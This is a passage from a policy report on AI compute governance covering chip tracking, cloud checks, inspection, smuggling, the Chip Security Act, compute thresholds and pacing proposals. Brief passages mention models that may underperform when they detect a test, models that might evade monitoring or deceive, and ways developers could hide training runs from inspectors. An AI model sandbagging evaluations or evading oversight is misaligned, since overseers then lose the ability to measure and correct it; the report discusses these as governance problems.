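| Location checks | How quickly a chip answers a signal | The chip maker or an inspector | That the chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Near-term in software |
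| Identity checks by cloud providers | The customer, its owners and its stated purpose | The provider, which may have to report | Who is renting a lot of compute | Near-term |
| Data centre inspection | The chips on site and the power they use | Inspectors | That declared chips are where they should be | Usable now |
| Measurement of network traffic | Data passing between chips | A device that both sides have vetted | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Usable now where operators cooperate |
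| Secure attestation | A signed record of the program a chip ran | A regulator, who need not see the code | That a particular computation took place | Needs research |
| Features built into chips | The number of operations performed | Whoever issues the chip's licence | Total compute used | Needs research |

#### Following the chips

A full registry would track each chip from the factory to its destruction. The United States has started with a narrower system of export licences and reports. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the government considers likely transit points for smuggling. Chips for American-owned users are exempt if the exporter reports the parties, destination, product and quantity every month, according to National Law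 Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). These reports record where chips were supposed to go. Analysts can compare them with customs data to find countries that import far more chips than their data centres could use.

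A location check tests whether a chip is where it is claimed to be. A server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key stored on the chip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal gets there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years, about the price of 32 H100s. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main weakness is that someone who extracted the secret key could fake the reply.

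Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which it markets as a maintenance tool, can already do part of this (Nvidia, 2026). Customers install a small program on their servers that sends readings on power, temperature, faults and configuration to a service that Nvidia runs. It also reports each chip's location. Nvidia made the software generally available in May, and on 30 November announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that more than 100,000 chips are covered.

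Nvidia hasn't explained what would happen to a customer that refused to install the software. It also hasn't given a timetable or said how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), which adds that only the two newest generations of chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine. When the software was still optional, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to help much against smuggling, because an operator could decline it. Making it mandatory helps. A smuggler's customer still won't install it, but if Nvidia keeps a list of the chips that should be reporting, investigators can start with those that go silent.

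#### Checking who rents them

Developers can rent chips from a cloud provider instead of owning them, and the November rule covers this too. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world uses American-controlled chips to give a company based in China, or in any of about 20 other places, access to more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA. On the assumptions used above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 39 days to reach 10^24.

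Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, exporters must treat that as a red flag and resolve it. The rule may exceed the department's powers over remote access, as may the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department itself had argued for a statute to expand those powers.

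The rule concerns who owns the customer, regardless of what the customer is training. A domestic version could be simpler. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, power and network use for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. Providers would not see what a customer rented elsewhere, so a regulator would have to combine their totals. Cloud records also don't cover companies that train on their own chips.

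#### Going to look

Inspectors could visit the data centres that companies declare. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately by counting the chips in each one and installing cameras to check that none are removed. The visits require many staff, and between visits inspectors could rely only on the cameras.

Electricity meters can also help detect training runs, which draw a lot of power at a steady rate. Ansari puts the figure for BLOOM, a language model that is tiny by current standards, at 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. But climate simulations can produce a similar pattern, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would cause false alarms. Infrared images can reveal heat from an undeclared site, but Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

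#### Measuring what the chips are doing

Software can often recognise AI training from external measurements such as power draw and network traffic. In one test that Ansari reports, classifiers did this with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The test did not include attempts to fool the classifiers, and Ansari found no systematic testing of how they perform against such attempts.

Baker and colleagues describe a more direct method, a network tap that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the operator had declared. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit how much data can pass. Chips that train a model together have to exchange very large updates, while a chatbot's answer is a small amount of text. An inspector could therefore let a group of 128 chips, for example, communicate freely with each other but limit the group's connection to anything outside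 it. The group could then serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would need modest changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Ansari is less hopeful, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

Attestation would let a chip certify which program it runs. Many modern processors have a sealed area that even their owner can't read or alter. A chip could use this area to sign a statement that a developer had run a required safety test, or that a training run had stayed under a limit, and the regulator could check the signature without seeing the model. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, however, and Ansari reports that the protection provided by the H100's sealed area did not yet extend across several chips working together.

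Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether the results match snapshots of the model that the developer saved along the way. If 1% of the stretches were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The inspector would need computers that both sides trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to provide. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need to learn how to detect records designed to pass such a check.

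The most ambitious proposals would have the chip itself measure how much computation it does. H100s already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Another design spreads thousands of small circuit blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari suspects that properly protected blocks would have to be larger. A third design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case beside the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. Some of these designs could also enforce a limit by slowing or stopping a chip whose licence had expired.

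Ansari cites an estimate that metering of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would enter use four years after that. If serious work had begun when the review appeared, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034.

### What the feasibility reviews concluded

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, asked whether rival states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They propose six layers of verification, each meant to reveal a violation on its own. One layer is on the chip, two use devices attached to it (network taps, and sensors that measure things like power), and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that determined states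 could get round the technical layers until research advances considerably. The human layers need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that could choose loyal staff.

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion eight months earlier. They found that most of the methods they examined were years from use, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often manage without them. They therefore think governments could soon verify many agreements if they badly wanted to. Scher went on to help draft the training-ban treaty, so he has a stake in that conclusion. But the two are frank about the difficulties in their review, where they rate checking that a known data centre isn't conducting a large training run as difficult overall.

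Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as metering on the chip and cryptographic proof of training, are the least developed of the 20 in the taxonomy. They may also arrive too late, because they depend on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, and China is spending heavily to end that concentration.

All three reviews rely mainly on published research, and Baker and colleagues also drew on 18 interviews with experts. The reviews are informed judgements about systems that mostly don't exist, and pressure can change how soon those systems are developed. Ansari rated software location checks as near-term in April, and by the end of November Nvidia was requiring some of its customers to install a version.

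Whether monitoring works depends more on who is trying to evade it than on any single rating. Ansari distinguishes companies trying to save money or avoid paperwork from governments with their own chip laboratories. The leading American developers have known premises and thousands of employees who might talk. Billing records, inspections and whistleblower rewards would probably be enough to stop one of them from hiding a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and all of these could start without new chips. A treaty has to work against a government that controls the site, the staff and perhaps the chip factory. Compute monitoring is therefore much closer to being ready to support domestic disclosure or pacing rules than to underpin a worldwide ban.

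### What smuggling shows about the chips already sold

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has found the chips hard to track. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had long denied this, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

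Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Around the end of October, Huang said of Megaspeed that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". At the hearing he said Nvidia had learned that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and had put the company on a no-sell list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told senators he had found no proof that it had smuggled chips. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, although a person familiar with the matter told WKYU that investigators don't see Nvidia as a target.

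The Commerce Department was even slower than Nvidia, adding Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Huang also admitted a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He says he never suspected such ties. Whatever the investigations find, a seller has a conflict of interest when it is also the main source of information about its best customers.

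Nobody has a good estimate of how many chips have reached China. C4ADS identified only $13.4 million worth of restricted chips moving along regional trade routes in the transactions it examined from 2022 to 2025. But in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, cites reports of at least eight networks with deals above $100 million each. If each had moved exactly $100 million of H100s at the 2025 price, the total would be about 25,600 chips. If those chips were all in one place, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in under four months. Smuggled chips probably go to many buyers, so this is an upper limit on what those particular chips could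 do together, but it is large enough to worry anyone trying to enforce a ban.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has responded with a bill to track chips, the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to go into the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law, but it hadn't by 4 December.

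The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking or inventorying advanced chips sent abroad. The House committee's version didn't require electronic tracking or remote shut-off, and it let the commerce secretary waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). An earlier proposal by Representative Bill Foster, described by Reuters in 2025, aimed to keep unlicensed chips from starting.

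In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, identifies weaknesses in the Act's March text. The department could choose "periodic" audits, which a dishonest operator might anticipate, and would have up to a year to impose any requirement. The same clause refers to techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law, which might give chip makers an argument against adopting better ones later.

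The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. At the hearing, Huang told senators that the supply chain made it difficult, if not impossible, to know exactly where chips end up (WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan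 hearing*). He was describing a chain of resellers, and the difficulty of tracing chips through it is a good reason to build location tracking into the chips themselves.

Even a strict version of the Act would reveal little about frontier training in America, because it covers exported chips and tracks where they are, not what they are running. It could still get chip makers and officials used to keeping the inventory that any broader scheme would need.

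### Objections and replies

Monitoring can expose people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Cloud records reveal when a customer works, how much computing it does and sometimes what kind of problem it is studying, so a government that collected them could learn a lot about hospitals, universities and political groups. Some safeguards are possible. Location checks can be coarse enough to show only a chip's region. Baker and colleagues would limit oversight to uses involving thousands of chips, which would exempt nearly everyone as long as the threshold stayed high. The accounting example shows why an enforcer would want to lower it.

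Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the companies being monitored have the most to lose. Anthropic, which redacted much of METR's evidence to keep it from competitors, would presumably object more strongly to a government device that read the traffic between its chips. Attestation and trusted computers are supposed to solve this by giving the inspector an answer without the data behind it. Ansari thinks that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict. The methods that inspectors could use soonest also require them to be on site.

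Cost is a weak objection to the simple monitoring tools. Software location checks cost almost nothing compared with the chips, and cloud providers already collect most of the records they would need. Replacing chips that aren't secure enough, or keeping inspectors at every large site in the world, would be expensive. Those are costs of a treaty that has to withstand cheating by governments, and a domestic reporting rule could avoid most of them.

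A government could also misuse its monitoring tools. A chip registry would show a hostile administration which laboratories to threaten, and a remote off-switch would let it carry out the threat. The June order against Fable 5 showed how fast officials can act. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a tool that can enforce rules as well as monitor. An earlier draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia says its own software can't turn anything off. Keeping monitoring tools separate from any means of disabling chips seems safest, although other countries may not trust even American tools that only monitor.

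Undeclared chips could defeat the accounting altogether, since an inspector can only add up the hours of known chips. Registering every new chip at the factory would stop the gap from growing, and the chips already in hiding would gradually wear out or become obsolete. In the meantime, investigators would have to rely on informants. In May, the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines collected from illegal chip exporters, and it was then waiting for a vote in the House. Someone who reported a company the size of Megaspeed could receive a very large reward.

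The objection most likely to grow stronger over time is that developers may stop needing large sites. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and nobody knows whether the method can keep up. Ansari thinks that if it did, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips wherever they are and monitoring fairly small sites too, perhaps those with a few thousand chips. That might work, but it would mean monitoring many more owners with no interest in frontier AI, and it would strengthen the privacy objection.

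Developers have little reason today to split a training run across many sites, because doing so is slower and more awkward than using one large site. A rule that only required them to report their runs would hardly change that. But under a ban or a strict limit on the pace of development, developers could gain a great deal by hiding a run, so a regulator couldn't assume monitoring would still work just because it had worked under a reporting rule.

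## Does training compute still show which models need oversight?

An accurate count of chip-hours shows how much compute a developer used. California and the European Union treat that amount as a sign of how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model may be. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than California's threshold.

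### Why legislators chose training compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, describes the advantages of these thresholds. Nobody can train a frontier model without compute. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards. A number is less open to legal dispute than a word like "powerful". The largest runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

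The estimate is simple. As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or short piece of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta could have done this calculation before training began. The result is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

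Compute had also tracked capability well. Researchers had found that a model's loss, the error in its predictions of text it hasn't seen, falls smoothly as training compute rises. Practical skills improved less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the skill seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Such jumps were a further reason to look closely at big models. But the law journal article recommends that officials use compute only as a filter for deciding which models to examine, and that legislators include a way to update the threshold.

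| Rule or proposal | Compute threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26, and later also $100 million in compute costs | A safety plan and a duty of reasonable care |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test, secure and report |
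| SB 53, California | 10^26 | A transparency report, and more for large companies |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10^24 | Prohibition |

The European threshold is the more flexible of the two in force. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. He expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office can't evaluate every model to find the dangerous ones.

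Neither number is known to be the point at which models become dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says no research showed that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

### What Anthropic disclosed

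The disclosure came from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic later confirmed that its figure includes post-training.

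Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be exceptions, above 10^26. He guessed that several of the smaller Opus models were below it. Developers usually keep training compute figures secret, so outsiders can only guess about individual models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so the company also has something to gain from a reputation for efficient training.

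If the figures are right, SB 53 didn't require a transparency report for most of this year's Claude models. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a more secretive developer with equally good methods could publish nothing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said on the same day that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). However, the models were OpenAI's, and McCandlish also said that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable in Europe, though future incidents may not be.

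### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

The best-known recent estimate of efficiency gains comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b.

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had built with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

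At that rate, a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today will cost about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. The time it takes to fall a hundredfold, to 10^24, is

ln(100) / ln(6) = 4.61 / 1.79 ≈ 2.6 years.

The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only three families of models, and the results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement per year. Other estimates differ too, partly because they measure different things.

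| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Cost after one year (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Older research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* | 4.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
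| 20-fold | MIRI | 5.0 × 10^24 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest rate in the table. It forecasts how much the compute needed to match an existing capability will fall in a single year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. That is a good objection to using the estimate as a measure of scientific progress. It is less reassuring for regulators, because if an inefficient model is the first to reach a dangerous ability, the next developer may need far less compute to copy it.

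DeepSeek-V3 was a strong model, but its training compute fell below both the European and Californian thresholds. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours used in its final training run with the 30.8 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. At the 40% utilisation assumed in the earlier chip-hour calculation, DeepSeek's run comes to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

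The cost may not fall as steadily as the table implies. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best in large training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis in which methods became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6 times more efficient excluding changes whose benefit depends on scale. A developer with few chips may therefore gain much less from new methods than a large company. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this and assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale.

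McCandlish thinks that as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, progress could accelerate even if training runs don't get much bigger.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, pretraining was usually thought to take about 99% of a model's training compute. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before it answered. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it beat every other frontier model at mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of them and almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. By mid-2025, outside observers thought that post-training took 10% to 20% of training compute.

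To show how much this later training can add, Kaplan compared four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a pretraining loss of 0.902 to 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. Loss isn't the same as compute, but developers spend compute on pretraining to lower it. A rule based on the strength of pretraining would have covered GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

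Pretraining still matters, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but this was partly because chips were scarce. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss figures suggest that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved quickly, though he adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Even if the improvement is real, it could come from better methods rather than bigger runs.

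Inference is even harder to account for in a training threshold. Many models do better on the same task when they reason for longer, so a customer can improve a model's performance after the developer has finished training it and a regulator has decided it is too small to need oversight. The capacity to do this is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

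### Lowering or moving the threshold

When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called the law's training compute threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June it has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. The lower threshold would probably cover many of the Claude models that SB 53 now misses.

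If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, though, a tenfold cut in the threshold would work for only about 15 months before models as capable as those now trained with 10^26 operations start to fall below it. Another tenfold cut would add another 15 months and cover more developers, most of them far from the frontier.

A legislature could schedule changes to the threshold in advance, but it would have to decide which models it wants to catch. If it wants reports on the most advanced models in the world, the threshold should follow the largest training runs and may have to rise. If it wants to catch every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold would have to keep falling. SB 1047's critics worried that its threshold would become too low, because cheaper compute would bring more and more ordinary models under the bill, and its sponsors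 added the $100 million condition to reassure them. Anthropic's disclosure is an example of a threshold being too high. A regulator could adjust the threshold each year, but Ho and colleagues' range of estimates would give it little guidance.

Officials also have to decide what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the compute used to produce synthetic data, to run training that fails and has to be restarted, and to keep training a model after release. The EU includes synthetic data and fine-tuning. If two states set the same threshold but count compute differently, one could regulate a model that the other doesn't, and a developer near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the counting method that gives the lower total.

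### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of this by regulating developers that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. A regulator could identify these firms from their accounts. The firms' duties would cover everything they do, including how they protect secret algorithms and guard against sabotage by employees. American law already regulates banks and insurers as whole firms, partly because their products change too fast for separate rules on each.

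Regulating developers by company size is probably the best repair to compute thresholds for disclosure and audits. Anthropic would be covered whether its next model took 10^27 FLOP or 10^25, so it couldn't avoid the rules by training more efficiently. Several American rules already consider a company's size, but usually in addition to its models' compute. SB 53's heaviest duties and Anthropic's proposed framework apply only to large companies with models above a compute threshold, so a rich developer whose models all stayed below it would be exempt. The FRONTIER Act also reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending, according to a first look at the bill in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

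A company-based rule with a spending threshold designed for OpenAI would miss smaller developers that reproduce a capability later. If the compute needed for a capability does fall from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^24 in 2.6 years, a developer could then reproduce it with 1,000 H100s in about 29 days. Those chips would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices, and much less to rent. Society may have had time to prepare for the capability by then, but the rule would no longer control who has it.

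### Measuring capability directly

Legislators could also write laws that apply to models with specific dangerous abilities. Kaplan wants developers to measure finished models with a broad index of capability, test whether the models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the results.

Better algorithms can't make a capability trigger out of date, because it applies however the developer achieved the result. But like release tests, it only works once the model exists, and the model may underperform if it detects a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which properties should cause alarm.

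A single capability index would miss some dangers, because a model with an unremarkable overall score could still be exceptional at designing pathogens. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. Scores also vary with the prompt, the surrounding software and how long the model has to think, so a law would need to specify all three or leave them to an evaluator.

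These difficulties are a reason to combine the triggers. A company's spending could determine whether it has to test its models, and the results could determine which models face stricter rules. A low compute threshold would still help find unknown developers, provided that crossing it required only a short notice to the regulator. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a similar filter.

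### Why a ban has the same problem

If a disclosure law's threshold is outdated, regulators miss some reports until the legislature amends it. An outdated threshold has worse consequences for a training ban, because somebody may be able to build any model that falls below it.

At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fall below the threshold in Scher and colleagues' treaty in 2.6 years, rather than the roughly four years implied by the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues assumed. If the capability takes only 3 × 10^25 FLOP today, as Anthropic's disclosure makes plausible for some strong models, it would fall below the threshold in 1.9 years. Inspectors would still have to approve runs just below the threshold, but the ban might have to last decades, and in about five years today's 10^26 capability would take little enough compute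 to train without permission.

For this reason their treaty restricts research as well as training. Efficiency improves because people look for better methods and test them. A cap on large runs would slow some of that work, especially if the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only at scale, but researchers could still test ideas on small models and publish the results. A ban that left such research legal would have to keep lowering its compute threshold, and would eventually have to monitor computers that ordinary businesses and universities own.

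One proposal for slowing AI, known as Plan A, would make new algorithms public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough. Nesov is less sure, because that depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, and the strongest models may need 10^26 FLOP or more even with this year's better methods.

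The Sanders-Casar bill and the British draft have no compute threshold that could become outdated, but their enforcers would face the same measurement problems as a regulator whose rules take effect when a model reaches a given capability.

A research ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. An algorithm can fit in a short document, and the same improvement might serve a medical model or a chatbot. The treaty exempts narrow applications, so inspectors would have to judge what research was for. Existing models and small clusters would also stay legal, so a researcher could use one of those models to look for better training methods and test them on 16 chips.

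## Can AI development be slowed without being stopped?

Pacing aims to slow AI progress while keeping it legal. Companies would keep building stronger models but take longer over each one, giving people time to study it and fix its faults before the next arrived. A ban on research, by contrast, would have to extend to clusters of 16 chips because its purpose is to stop progress. The main pacing proposals date from the second half of 2026, and several come from employees of the companies that would have to slow down.

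### The employees' letter

In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who runs its research institute, suggested temporarily slowing frontier AI development because AI might soon design and train its own successors. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, replied that the company was racing ahead while asking the government to save people from it. It also quotes Marcus, who called the suggestion a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option that Anthropic had no plans to take.

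The idea gained much wider support in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. They warned that development could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it, but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta AI's chief scientist) among them.

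In their open letter, frontier lab employees asked for a way to slow AI development later, in case they need one, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed that request. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstated it by describing the letter as a call to slow down.

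The letter's modest wording attracted people who disagree about what should happen next. The Decoder quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. The letter is good evidence that many insiders expect to need a way to slow development, but legislators can learn very little from it about which mechanism to create.

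### What Amodei proposes

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to start slowing down. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers couldn't learn much from them about models that might, as they can from today's models. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would spend the time on alignment, testing, more careful operations, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

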